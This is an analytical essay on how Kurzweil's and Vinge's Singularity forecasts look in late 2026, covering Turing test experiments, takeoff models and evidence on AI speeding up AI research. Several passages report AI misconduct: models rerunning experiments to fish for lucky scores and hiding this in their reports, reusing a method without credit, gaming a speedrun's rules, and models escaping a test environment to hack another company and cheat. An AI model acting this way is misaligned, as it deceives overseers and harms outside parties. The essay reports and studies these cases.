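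Alan Turing had left many details of his test open, including how long the conversation should last and how expert the judge should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled them in:

1. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one in the middle, chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know.
2. Each judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with each of the four candidates, who are the computer and the three foils. This takes 24 hours in all.
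3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
4. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
5. Its median rank must also equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking makes the test surprisingly hard. If a computer imitated people so perfectly that the judges could only guess, each judge would rank the candidates at random and call the lowest one the machine. The computer would then convince at least two judges 84% of the time, but it would rank high enough only 9 times in 16, or 56%, so even a perfect imitation would fail almost half of all trials.

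A full session consists of at least three trials, and the published rules leave open whether the computer has to pass all of them. The committee will have to decide this before the bet can be settled. The flawless imitation succeeds in 92% of three-trial sessions if one pass is enough, but in only 18% if it has to pass all three.

The rules also define a human, by the standards of 2001, as someone who has not used machines, inside or outside the body, to enhance their intelligence. If the committee reads this strictly, it may have trouble finding qualified judges in 2029.

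Kurzweil has not claimed success on weak evidence. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil talked to it, was unimpressed and published the transcript. He said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

### The experiment of Jones and Bergen

The best evidence so far comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, who released their results in March 2025 and published them in a leading scientific journal in 2026. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the method. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. If a program is indistinguishable from people, judges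 will choose it half the time.

The judges and human witnesses were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Some of the programs were prompted to play an introverted young person who knew a lot about internet culture and slang. Others were told only that they were taking part in a Turing test. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) also reports a second experiment, with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes of conversation.

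| How often judges took the program for the person | 5 minutes, playing a character | 5 minutes, no character | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% | – |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | – | 23% | 17% |

GPT-4.5 did not just match people at seeming human, it beat them by a wide margin. The longer conversations helped judges to spot ELIZA, but did nothing to help them against LLaMa, which scored 56% both times. (GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but they are different models, so this doesn't show that the extra time exposed it.)

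A Finnish experiment gave a similar result in a language with far less text for models to learn from. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges finished 36 games with 17 correct answers, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided. That is very close to chance, but 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine. Judges who were typically right twice as often as they were wrong could have produced the same result.

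None of this settles the wager, which gives judges two hours with each candidate, eight times as long as the longest conversations in Jones and Bergen's experiments. The judges in those experiments mostly made small talk and tended to trust a partner who made typing errors or didn't know something. Kapor's representative on the committee will presumably look for judges who know how language models fail and have planned their two hours accordingly.

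The models' dependence on a prompt is not much of a problem for Kurzweil, because his rules let every candidate invent a life story and don't stop a programmer from telling the computer how to behave. It matters more for what a pass would prove. Bergen thinks the models can appear human but are not as good at working out for themselves how to do it.

People who accept these numbers still disagree about what passing the test means. A comment in the journal *Nature*, reposted as Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), cites the 73% as evidence that machines now have the flexible, general competence that Turing had in mind. Bergen, who ran the experiment, says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", because AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

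Bergen's reading is more convincing, because GPT-4.5 won partly by making human mistakes. A machine that could prove a hard theorem in seconds would have to hide this from the judges to pass. The Turing test is therefore a poor measure of the above-human abilities that matter for a Singularity. Kurzweil was also right to call a pass "just the precursor".

Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win his Turing test bet. In September 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 85% on its page *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), where 524 people had made predictions. For a similar test, with long conversations and well-informed judges who try to identify the machine, their central estimate was April 2029. The same page gave only a 12% chance that before 2030 an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months on a retail website. Most people could not do that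 either, but the two numbers show that forecasters thought a successful conversation proved little about an AI's other abilities.

### Kurzweil's dates now

In an interview about *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil told Science Friday that he saw no reason to change his prediction for the Turing test, though he thought it would probably come true before 2029. By then, most people he heard from expected it sooner than he did. He also kept 2045 as his date for the Singularity.

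*Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (MIT SHASS, 2025) reports that Kurzweil repeated the 2045 date in a lecture at MIT in October 2025. He said that by then people will have fully merged with AI and their intelligence will expand "a millionfold". In 2005 he had chosen 2045 because he expected the computers made that year to equal a billion times all human intelligence. The two numbers may measure different things, but the newer one is a thousand times smaller and the date hasn't changed, so Kurzweil seems more attached to the year than to the calculation behind it.

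Kurzweil has changed the details of his predicted merger between humans and machines. In 2001 he expected tiny robots to be scanning brains from inside the capillaries by around 2030. In 2025 he predicted that robots in the capillaries would connect the brain to the cloud in the 2030s. No robot of this kind is close to entering a human brain, so this looks like another forecast in which biology and hardware take longer than he predicted.

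Kurzweil's next important date is 2032. By then, he says, medical progress will give people back a full year of life expectancy for each year they live, and after that more than a year. He added that the people most diligent about their health will benefit first. That may well be true of any new treatment, but it means nobody can use national life expectancy statistics to refute him in 2032. Someone would first have to decide who was diligent enough, which would lead to the same kind of argument as the one over "common".

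### Four years left for Vinge

Vinge made fewer predictions and worded the main one better. His predicted period ends with 2030, and his test is strict. It requires surpassing humans in every intellectual and creative respect, so it isn't met if people are still better at one important skill.

Some of the evidence from late 2026 would have astonished Vinge's audience in 1993. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many of the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove since 1859. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

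In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In the 1990s, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan had found a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links, but it relied on random choices. The new algorithm is the first to achieve this without them. In a passage that Scott Aaronson quoted on his blog, Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

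This only partly fits Vinge's idea of intelligence amplification. Three people and a machine achieved something that people alone had not, but the insight came from the machine and the people checked it. In Vinge's version, the human supplies the goals and the insight, while the machine supplies speed and memory.

These results show that AI can surpass every human who has tried a particular problem, but not that it surpasses humans at mathematics as a whole, which also includes choosing good problems and inventing worthwhile theories. Both problems were already famous, and people could check the answers.

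The results are different for ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and operations. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of their colleagues. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of it and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

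Epoch AI's employees set a high standard because they are specialists who know what the organisation wants. Many capable people would also do worse than them, and two of the models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. But the high standard is appropriate, because Vinge's test compares machines with the best humans rather than average ones.

The models' failures are more interesting than their scores. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by humans, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to improve by judging its own results. In 2010 Vinge told an audience of AI researchers that he thought they would achieve everything AI optimists had ever hoped for, and that if they didn't, the remaining problems would be "revelations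 in themselves". One such problem is that a system can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail to identify the most important paragraph of a report.

So nothing has met Vinge's test. No machine, network or enhanced human surpassed people in every intellectual and creative respect by December 2026.

Computers have come much closer to human ability since 1993, though. Back then they could not beat the world chess champion, reliably take dictation from a stranger or describe what was in a photograph. They were better than people at arithmetic, searching and a few board games, and worse at nearly everything else that needed thought. People now argue about whether models are good enough to replace the staff of a research institute.

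It is possible to put rough numbers on what this does to Vinge's forecast. Take the imaginary person who in 2005 gave a Singularity a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, spread evenly over 25 years. About 21 of those years have gone. If this person had learned nothing except that it had not happened yet, the chance would now be

(0.5 × 4/25) / (1 − 0.5 × 21/25) ≈ 14%

To get back to 50%, the person would need evidence about six times as likely if a Singularity happens by 2030 as if it doesn't. The AI of 2026 might be evidence that strong, since few people who expected slow progress would have predicted its mathematical results. But these results could just as well occur if AI becomes very good at problems with checkable answers and improves more slowly at everything else, and Epoch AI's test results roughly fit that pattern.

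Spreading the probability evenly across Vinge's window is also unfair to him, because he expected software to lag behind hardware and so had reason to favour the later years. Someone who had put most of the probability in the late 2020s would have had less of it ruled out so far. If 2030 ends without a Singularity, Vinge's dates will have been wrong, however impressive the machines are by then.

### What people expect now

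On 6 December 2026 the a16z podcast released an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman expected AI to bring nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. He also said it was hard to have a strong intuition about how fast models much smarter than people would achieve these things.

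Altman runs a company that sells AI, so he benefits when people believe it is about to become extraordinarily powerful. That can't fully explain his prediction, because in the same interview he argued for limits on how far and how fast such systems should be allowed to improve. The larger problem is that he gave no date. His "eve" could last decades, and without a date or a test nobody will be able to say that he was wrong.

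In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Parity is a much lower standard than Vinge's, and the forecast is more than a year old, which is a long time in this field. Their range for the long and hostile Turing test, which is a test of conversation, ran from September 2026 to December 2033, a spread of seven years even among people who agreed that it was coming.

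In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) wrote in October that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. He meant this sceptically, since fusion is famous for always being 20 years away, although taken literally it gives 2046, within a year of Kurzweil's date. Quiggin thinks so little has changed that he reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book as his argument. The comparison with fusion was fairer in 2005, because AI now does a great deal of useful work, some of it better than any person, while fusion reactors still don't sell electricity. Quiggin may still be right about the date, because it has turned out to be much easier to make AI superhuman at some things than at everything.

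## Whether AI progress has begun to feed on itself

An AI only has to be good at AI research to start the runaway that Good described, even if people still beat it at other things. If AI can improve AI faster than people can, it may soon overcome its remaining weaknesses, and minds that pass Vinge's test could follow within a few years. Otherwise AI will improve about as fast as human researchers and their budgets allow, and people will have very capable tools and more time to get used to them.

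The division is inexact. People might still build a superhuman mind without this feedback, but it would take longer. The feedback might also work only for problems with checkable answers, in which case AI would improve quickly at programming and mathematics but stay mediocre at tasks that need judgement.

### Hours or years

Vinge (2005) wrote that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended, whereas a hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes "without obvious precursors". He counted Kurzweil among those who expected a soft one. In the same month, Kurzweil remarked that other believers in the Singularity considered him somewhat conservative for this view.

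Vinge was fairly hopeful about a soft takeoff, but he thought a hard takeoff would be more like a natural disaster than a technological change. It might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race, and quite possibly nobody could plan for it. He still considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely. In his 2008 essay, which Gizmodo quotes, he imagined a research group trying variations on its theory until one experiment works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours".

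He had two reasons. One was his old comparison with the rise of humans, which is poor evidence for a change within hours because that rise took many thousands of years. The other was the Slammer worm, malicious code that infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes in January 2003. A better AI program could spread across existing machines just as quickly. But Slammer only copied itself, whereas an AI that improves itself must also find the improvements, and that may take long experiments.

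### A model of the feedback

How long a takeoff lasts depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner or later. A simple model has two quantities. The first, A, is the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. The second, R, is the amount of research that goes into improving the software.

percentage growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β), where c is a constant

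The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower λ means that they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, as long as the number of researchers stays the same.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

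In both examples below, β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

Example 1, the runaway: λ = 1.2. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 87%, as long as the last. The second takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1. The whole infinite series adds up to

12 / (1 − 2^(−0.2)) ≈ 93 months

This is the hyperbolic growth of Good's argument, with a finite date built in.

In Example 2, the slowdown, λ is 0.7. AI does all the research and keeps getting better, but each doubling takes 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as long as the last. The second takes 14.8 months and the third 18.2.

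| Months for each doubling | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 12 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 12 | 27.6 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 12 | 78 |
| First ten together | 70 | 120 | 363 |

So complete automation of AI research is not enough for a runaway. It also needs λ to be greater than β.

Even the runaway growth in Example 1 starts slowly. After 31 months, the doubling time has fallen from 12 months to 9, which could easily be due to luck or a bigger budget. After 81 months, the software is about 33,000 times as efficient as at the start, and all further growth comes in the following year. Doublings take less than Vinge's 100 hours only after the first 33, when the software is more than eight billion times as efficient. This takeoff would be soft for most of its length and would turn hard at the end only if software can be improved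 that much.

The size of the exponents matters as well as their ratio. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is still 1.2, but the series takes 179 months instead of 93.

### Estimating the returns

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses the letter r for the ratio λ/β. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below.

Two growth rates are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose research input has risen for years while a technology has improved at a steady percentage rate. The extra work must then just offset the growing difficulty, which in the model means that

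r = growth rate of the technology / growth rate of research input

Bloom and his colleagues' figures give an r of about 5 for Moore's law, because the number of transistors grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%. Their estimates imply an r of about one third for the American economy as a whole. Chips therefore pass the test easily, even though ideas for improving them got harder to find. Progress in chips didn't run away because people still did the research, and the number of people grew slowly.

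For AI software, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.5 times a year. If research input doubled once a year, r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of input, is 1.5, which implies runaway progress. But if the input that mattered was computing power, which grew four- to fivefold a year for the leading training runs, r is only about 0.7, which implies a slowdown.

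Other kinds of software have longer records. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho compared the improvement in several kinds of program with the work put into them. They estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error.

Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that r for AI software is probably above 1, so full automation of AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves algorithms and data without needing more chips. Later that year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to work out its size. They simulated many possible futures, drawing three uncertain numbers from ranges they considered plausible:

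- full automation speeds up software progress between 2-fold and 32-fold at first;
- r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, and falls as software approaches its limits;
- those limits lie between a million and ten million billion times today's efficiency.

They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. By Vinge's 100-hour standard, even ten years of progress in one year is a soft takeoff, though it might still be too fast for a government that takes two years to pass a law.

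The range for r includes both of the worked examples, so the 60% depends heavily on the judgement used to choose the ranges. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argues that the debate rests on weak data and poorly specified models. It finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence for increasing returns, and recommends targeted experiments as the best way to learn more. One reader doubted that recommendation and wanted research on what stops AI from doing the actual tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its trouble learning on the job.

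### Can the research run out of computers?

AI researchers have to train models to find out which of their ideas work. That takes chips, which can't be copied like software. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing OpenAI used for research in 2024 went on experiments rather than the final training of models it released.

Suppose that research input depends equally on thinking and experiments, so that R = √(A × C), where C is the computing power for experiments. If AI takes over the thinking while C stays fixed, the exponent in Example 1 falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and the runaway becomes a slowdown. The runaway would continue only if thinking had an exponent of at least 0.83 in the formula for R, which would leave very little weight for computing power.

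Davidson thinks the limit is looser than that. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and a better researcher can learn more from each experiment and skip the ones that would fail. Much of this is right, but the point about software assumes that small experiments can stand in for large ones. If researchers must test each idea on a model about as big as the best current one, they can run few tests, however clever they are.

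Some recent evidence suggests that small experiments can understate the value of a new algorithm. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they eventually explained came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, so it would have looked like a modest improvement in a small test.

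This weakens Davidson's argument in two ways. Small experiments can miss the ideas that matter most, and some of the past progress in software was really due to bigger computers to run it on.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) collected data on researchers, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing, the same measure that Nordhaus used for the whole economy. When they counted total research computing, the elasticity was well above 1, so abundant research labor could make up for a shortage of chips. When they counted how many experiments near the largest size a company could afford, it was close to zero, so extra labor could hardly help.

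The data are too limited to show which of these two results is right. They cover four companies over ten years, and staff and computing mostly grew together in that time. No company has yet had an enormous supply of research labour but a fixed number of chips, which is the case of most interest.

Computing power is not fixed in practice either. The world's AI capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, so a shortage of experiments would hold progress to roughly the pace at which companies can build data centres. That is slow for a Singularity but fast by almost any other standard.

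### What AI does inside the laboratories

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went on paternity leave in November 2025. When he came back in late February, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code. They gave tasks to Claude, the company's AI model, and spent their time managing it and checking its work. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 458* that Claude now writes most of the company's code, that the volume of code has exploded, and that often "it is the humans that are slowing them down". In one experiment, a single person set the research directions and nine AI agents did the work.

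OpenAI has given a different kind of example, in which its GPT-5.6 Sol model post-trained a smaller model, Luna, autonomously. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a network that has learned to predict text into a useful assistant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the prompt for the job was fairly vague. OpenAI said this had saved its researchers several weeks. It also reported that researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled their output of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

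However, a share of code or a count of tokens is a poor measure of research. When code becomes easier to produce, people write more of it, including code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a better measure, modelled on the US government's database of what each occupation involves. It divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are only informed opinions, but they could show, for example, that AI has taken over most of the programming but very little of the planning.

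The companies also count decisions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, and that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 30 November states that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. These statements can both be true, because if people make fifty of a project's thousand choices, those fifty may include what to build and whether it worked.

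### Twice as fast

The best evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. From August to October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and AI use, including figures for unreleased models.

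METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. ("AI R&D" is research and development on AI itself.) The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

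The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

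METR's staff were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. They guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast.

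Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's loop.) Mowshowitz, a commentator who thinks this development could kill everyone, was surprised only that so many people were surprised. He adds that anyone looking just at released models could still argue that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models make that much harder to believe.

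This is stronger evidence for feedback than anything Vinge or Kurzweil had, but it is much weaker evidence for a runaway. When companies hand work over to AI, research input rises in one step, which speeds up progress whatever the returns are. In Example 2, automation that multiplied research input by 2.7 would double the pace at once, since 2.7^0.7 is about 2, but each doubling after that would still take 23% longer than the one before. A single doubling of the pace therefore fits both worked examples. Telling them apart would require seeing whether the pace keeps rising after AI has taken over all the work that is easy to hand over.

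The index has the same problem of scale as Good's argument. If a ten-point gain represents less improvement at the top of the scale than lower down, a score that rises twice as fast may reflect a smaller acceleration, or none. Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models have begun to reach top marks on many benchmarks. AP (2026) reported that the company is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omitted the qualifier "well-specified tasks".

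*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. This is a problem because more now depends on those measurements.

Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the dispute about computing, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a sensible reason whether or not the evidence is good.

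Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically meaningless, but a reader of the public version could easily have assumed a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

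### When AI does the research alone

METR also found that, without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Two experiments from 2026 suggest what AI still lacks.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, describes a test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, SDPO, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each model's task was to beat a strong existing method with 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access.

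Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and most of the advantage disappeared when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models then exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their notes show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

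This habit may hurt a laboratory with thousands of AI researchers more than a lack of ideas would. If the laboratory tests 1,000 useless methods once each, it should expect the luckiest to look more than three standard deviations better than average. Someone then has to repeat the test honestly, which takes more chip time, or check the work, which takes more of people's time.

Newer models knew of a good method, SDPO, but this did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra had evidently memorised details of SDPO. It got the highest score with a partial copy of the method and did not mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. So the models have difficulty carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

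The comparison puts the machines at a disadvantage, though, because it leaves out human failures. Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most human researchers who tried to invent a new training method with 3,000 processor-hours would also fail.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a broader test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, further credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

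| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. But they dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to the paper. They finished with hours left and more than half of the money for the AI model unspent.

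Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. They may have preferred their own way of answering the question. To check whether the software that managed the agents' work was at fault, the team repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This combination failed in nearly all the same ways.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, draw the consequences for a runaway and admit that they were already known as sceptics. They expect AI to speed up work that a computer can check, such as making existing systems more efficient, but not to produce a broad explosion that way. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design which states that the parts of a job you can't speed up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does half the work of research a hundred times faster and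 leaves the other half unchanged, the whole goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98 times as fast

By coincidence, that is almost the speed-up METR calculated from Anthropic's indicator, so the two kinds of evidence can be consistent. AI could be doubling the pace at Anthropic by doing only the engineering, while people still choose the questions and recognise the good answers. In that case, even infinitely fast engineering would add only another 1%, and the next doubling would have to come from the half of the work that Kirgis and his colleagues' agents did badly.

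Nobody knows what share of the work AI can speed up, and that share can change. If AI can do 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job gets done about 9 times faster, and at 99% it gets done about 50 times faster. Progress in automation can therefore look disappointing for a long time and then matter a great deal as the last slow tasks disappear.

AI systems already do useful research on narrow tasks. In one contest, researchers try to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable made real improvements to the best existing method but also broke the spirit of the rules, sometimes knowingly. People had to audit its solution to separate the real gains from the rest, because the score alone would have overstated Fable's ability as a researcher.

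### How soon could AI do all of it?

Some companies have set thresholds in advance. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed this threshold by 15 July, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither of the company's two thresholds for AI research. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, estimates a chance of about 30% that Google will report crossing one by late 2027. The companies define their thresholds differently, so this doesn't show that Google is behind Anthropic.

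Forecasts of full automation mostly extend current trends. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead research there by the middle of 2027, with nearly complete automation plausible by the end of that year. Like Kurzweil's curves, this projection is weak because it assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first. AI started with the tasks whose results a computer can check, and the remaining ones are harder to check that way.

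Clark expects AI systems that can design their own successors by December 2028. He helps run a company that would profit from such systems, but he also wrote that slowing their development would probably be good if the world could agree to it. His prediction has a date and a fairly clear test, which is more than most forecasts of a Singularity have. If it comes true, people will still need to measure how much better each successor is and how long it took to build, because a machine that designs its own successor could fit either of the two worked examples.

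## Who wants it, who resists it, and how fast society absorbs AI

Clark would like the world to slow the development of a technology that his own company is building. In 2013, Sterling didn't expect anyone to be building it or wanting to slow it down. He wrote that no major power group wanted a Singularity, in which case there would be no effort to restrain.

### Companies that say they want it

Sam Altman contradicted Sterling in June 2025, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company (Altman, 2025). Ilya Sutskever, one of the three winners of the 2012 image-recognition contest, left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

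Sterling found a Chinese example himself. Every January he and the writer Jon Lebkowsky hold a public conversation on the WELL, an online community. In *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky* (Sterling and Lebkowsky, 2026), he described a 91-page document from the Tengchong Forum, a meeting of scientists, university presidents and investors. It lists ten visions for 2049, with artificial superintelligence first, ahead of household robots and flying cars. Sterling thought it was "a manifesto" rather than state propaganda or hype. Another participant could find neither the document nor any confirmation of the attendance figures, so it is hard to know how much backing it has. But if Sterling read it correctly, he had found the kind of group whose existence he denied in 2013.

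His denial is still partly true, because he meant a cataclysm that abruptly ends the human era, and Altman doesn't want that. Altman expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, although he also thinks the decade will probably be wildly different from any before it. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that people in 1000 BC did both too, so Altman was promising little more than that humans would be alive.

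So the companies want superhuman intelligence but not the end of the human era, which Vinge thought would soon follow. If he was right, they are unintentionally working toward an outcome that Sterling said nobody wanted.

Altman is also careless with the word, and his account of when the singularity happens changed twice within eighteen months. In 2025 he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. By December he placed humanity only on the eve of it.

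His July remark came days after OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. Elon Musk agreed that the Singularity had begun. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it had not, because the models were still trying to finish a task people had set them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. He thought a Singularity would need AI that chose its own goals and could keep itself going. Jackson's test also differs from Vinge's, since a machine could surpass people in every intellectual respect and still do only what it was told.

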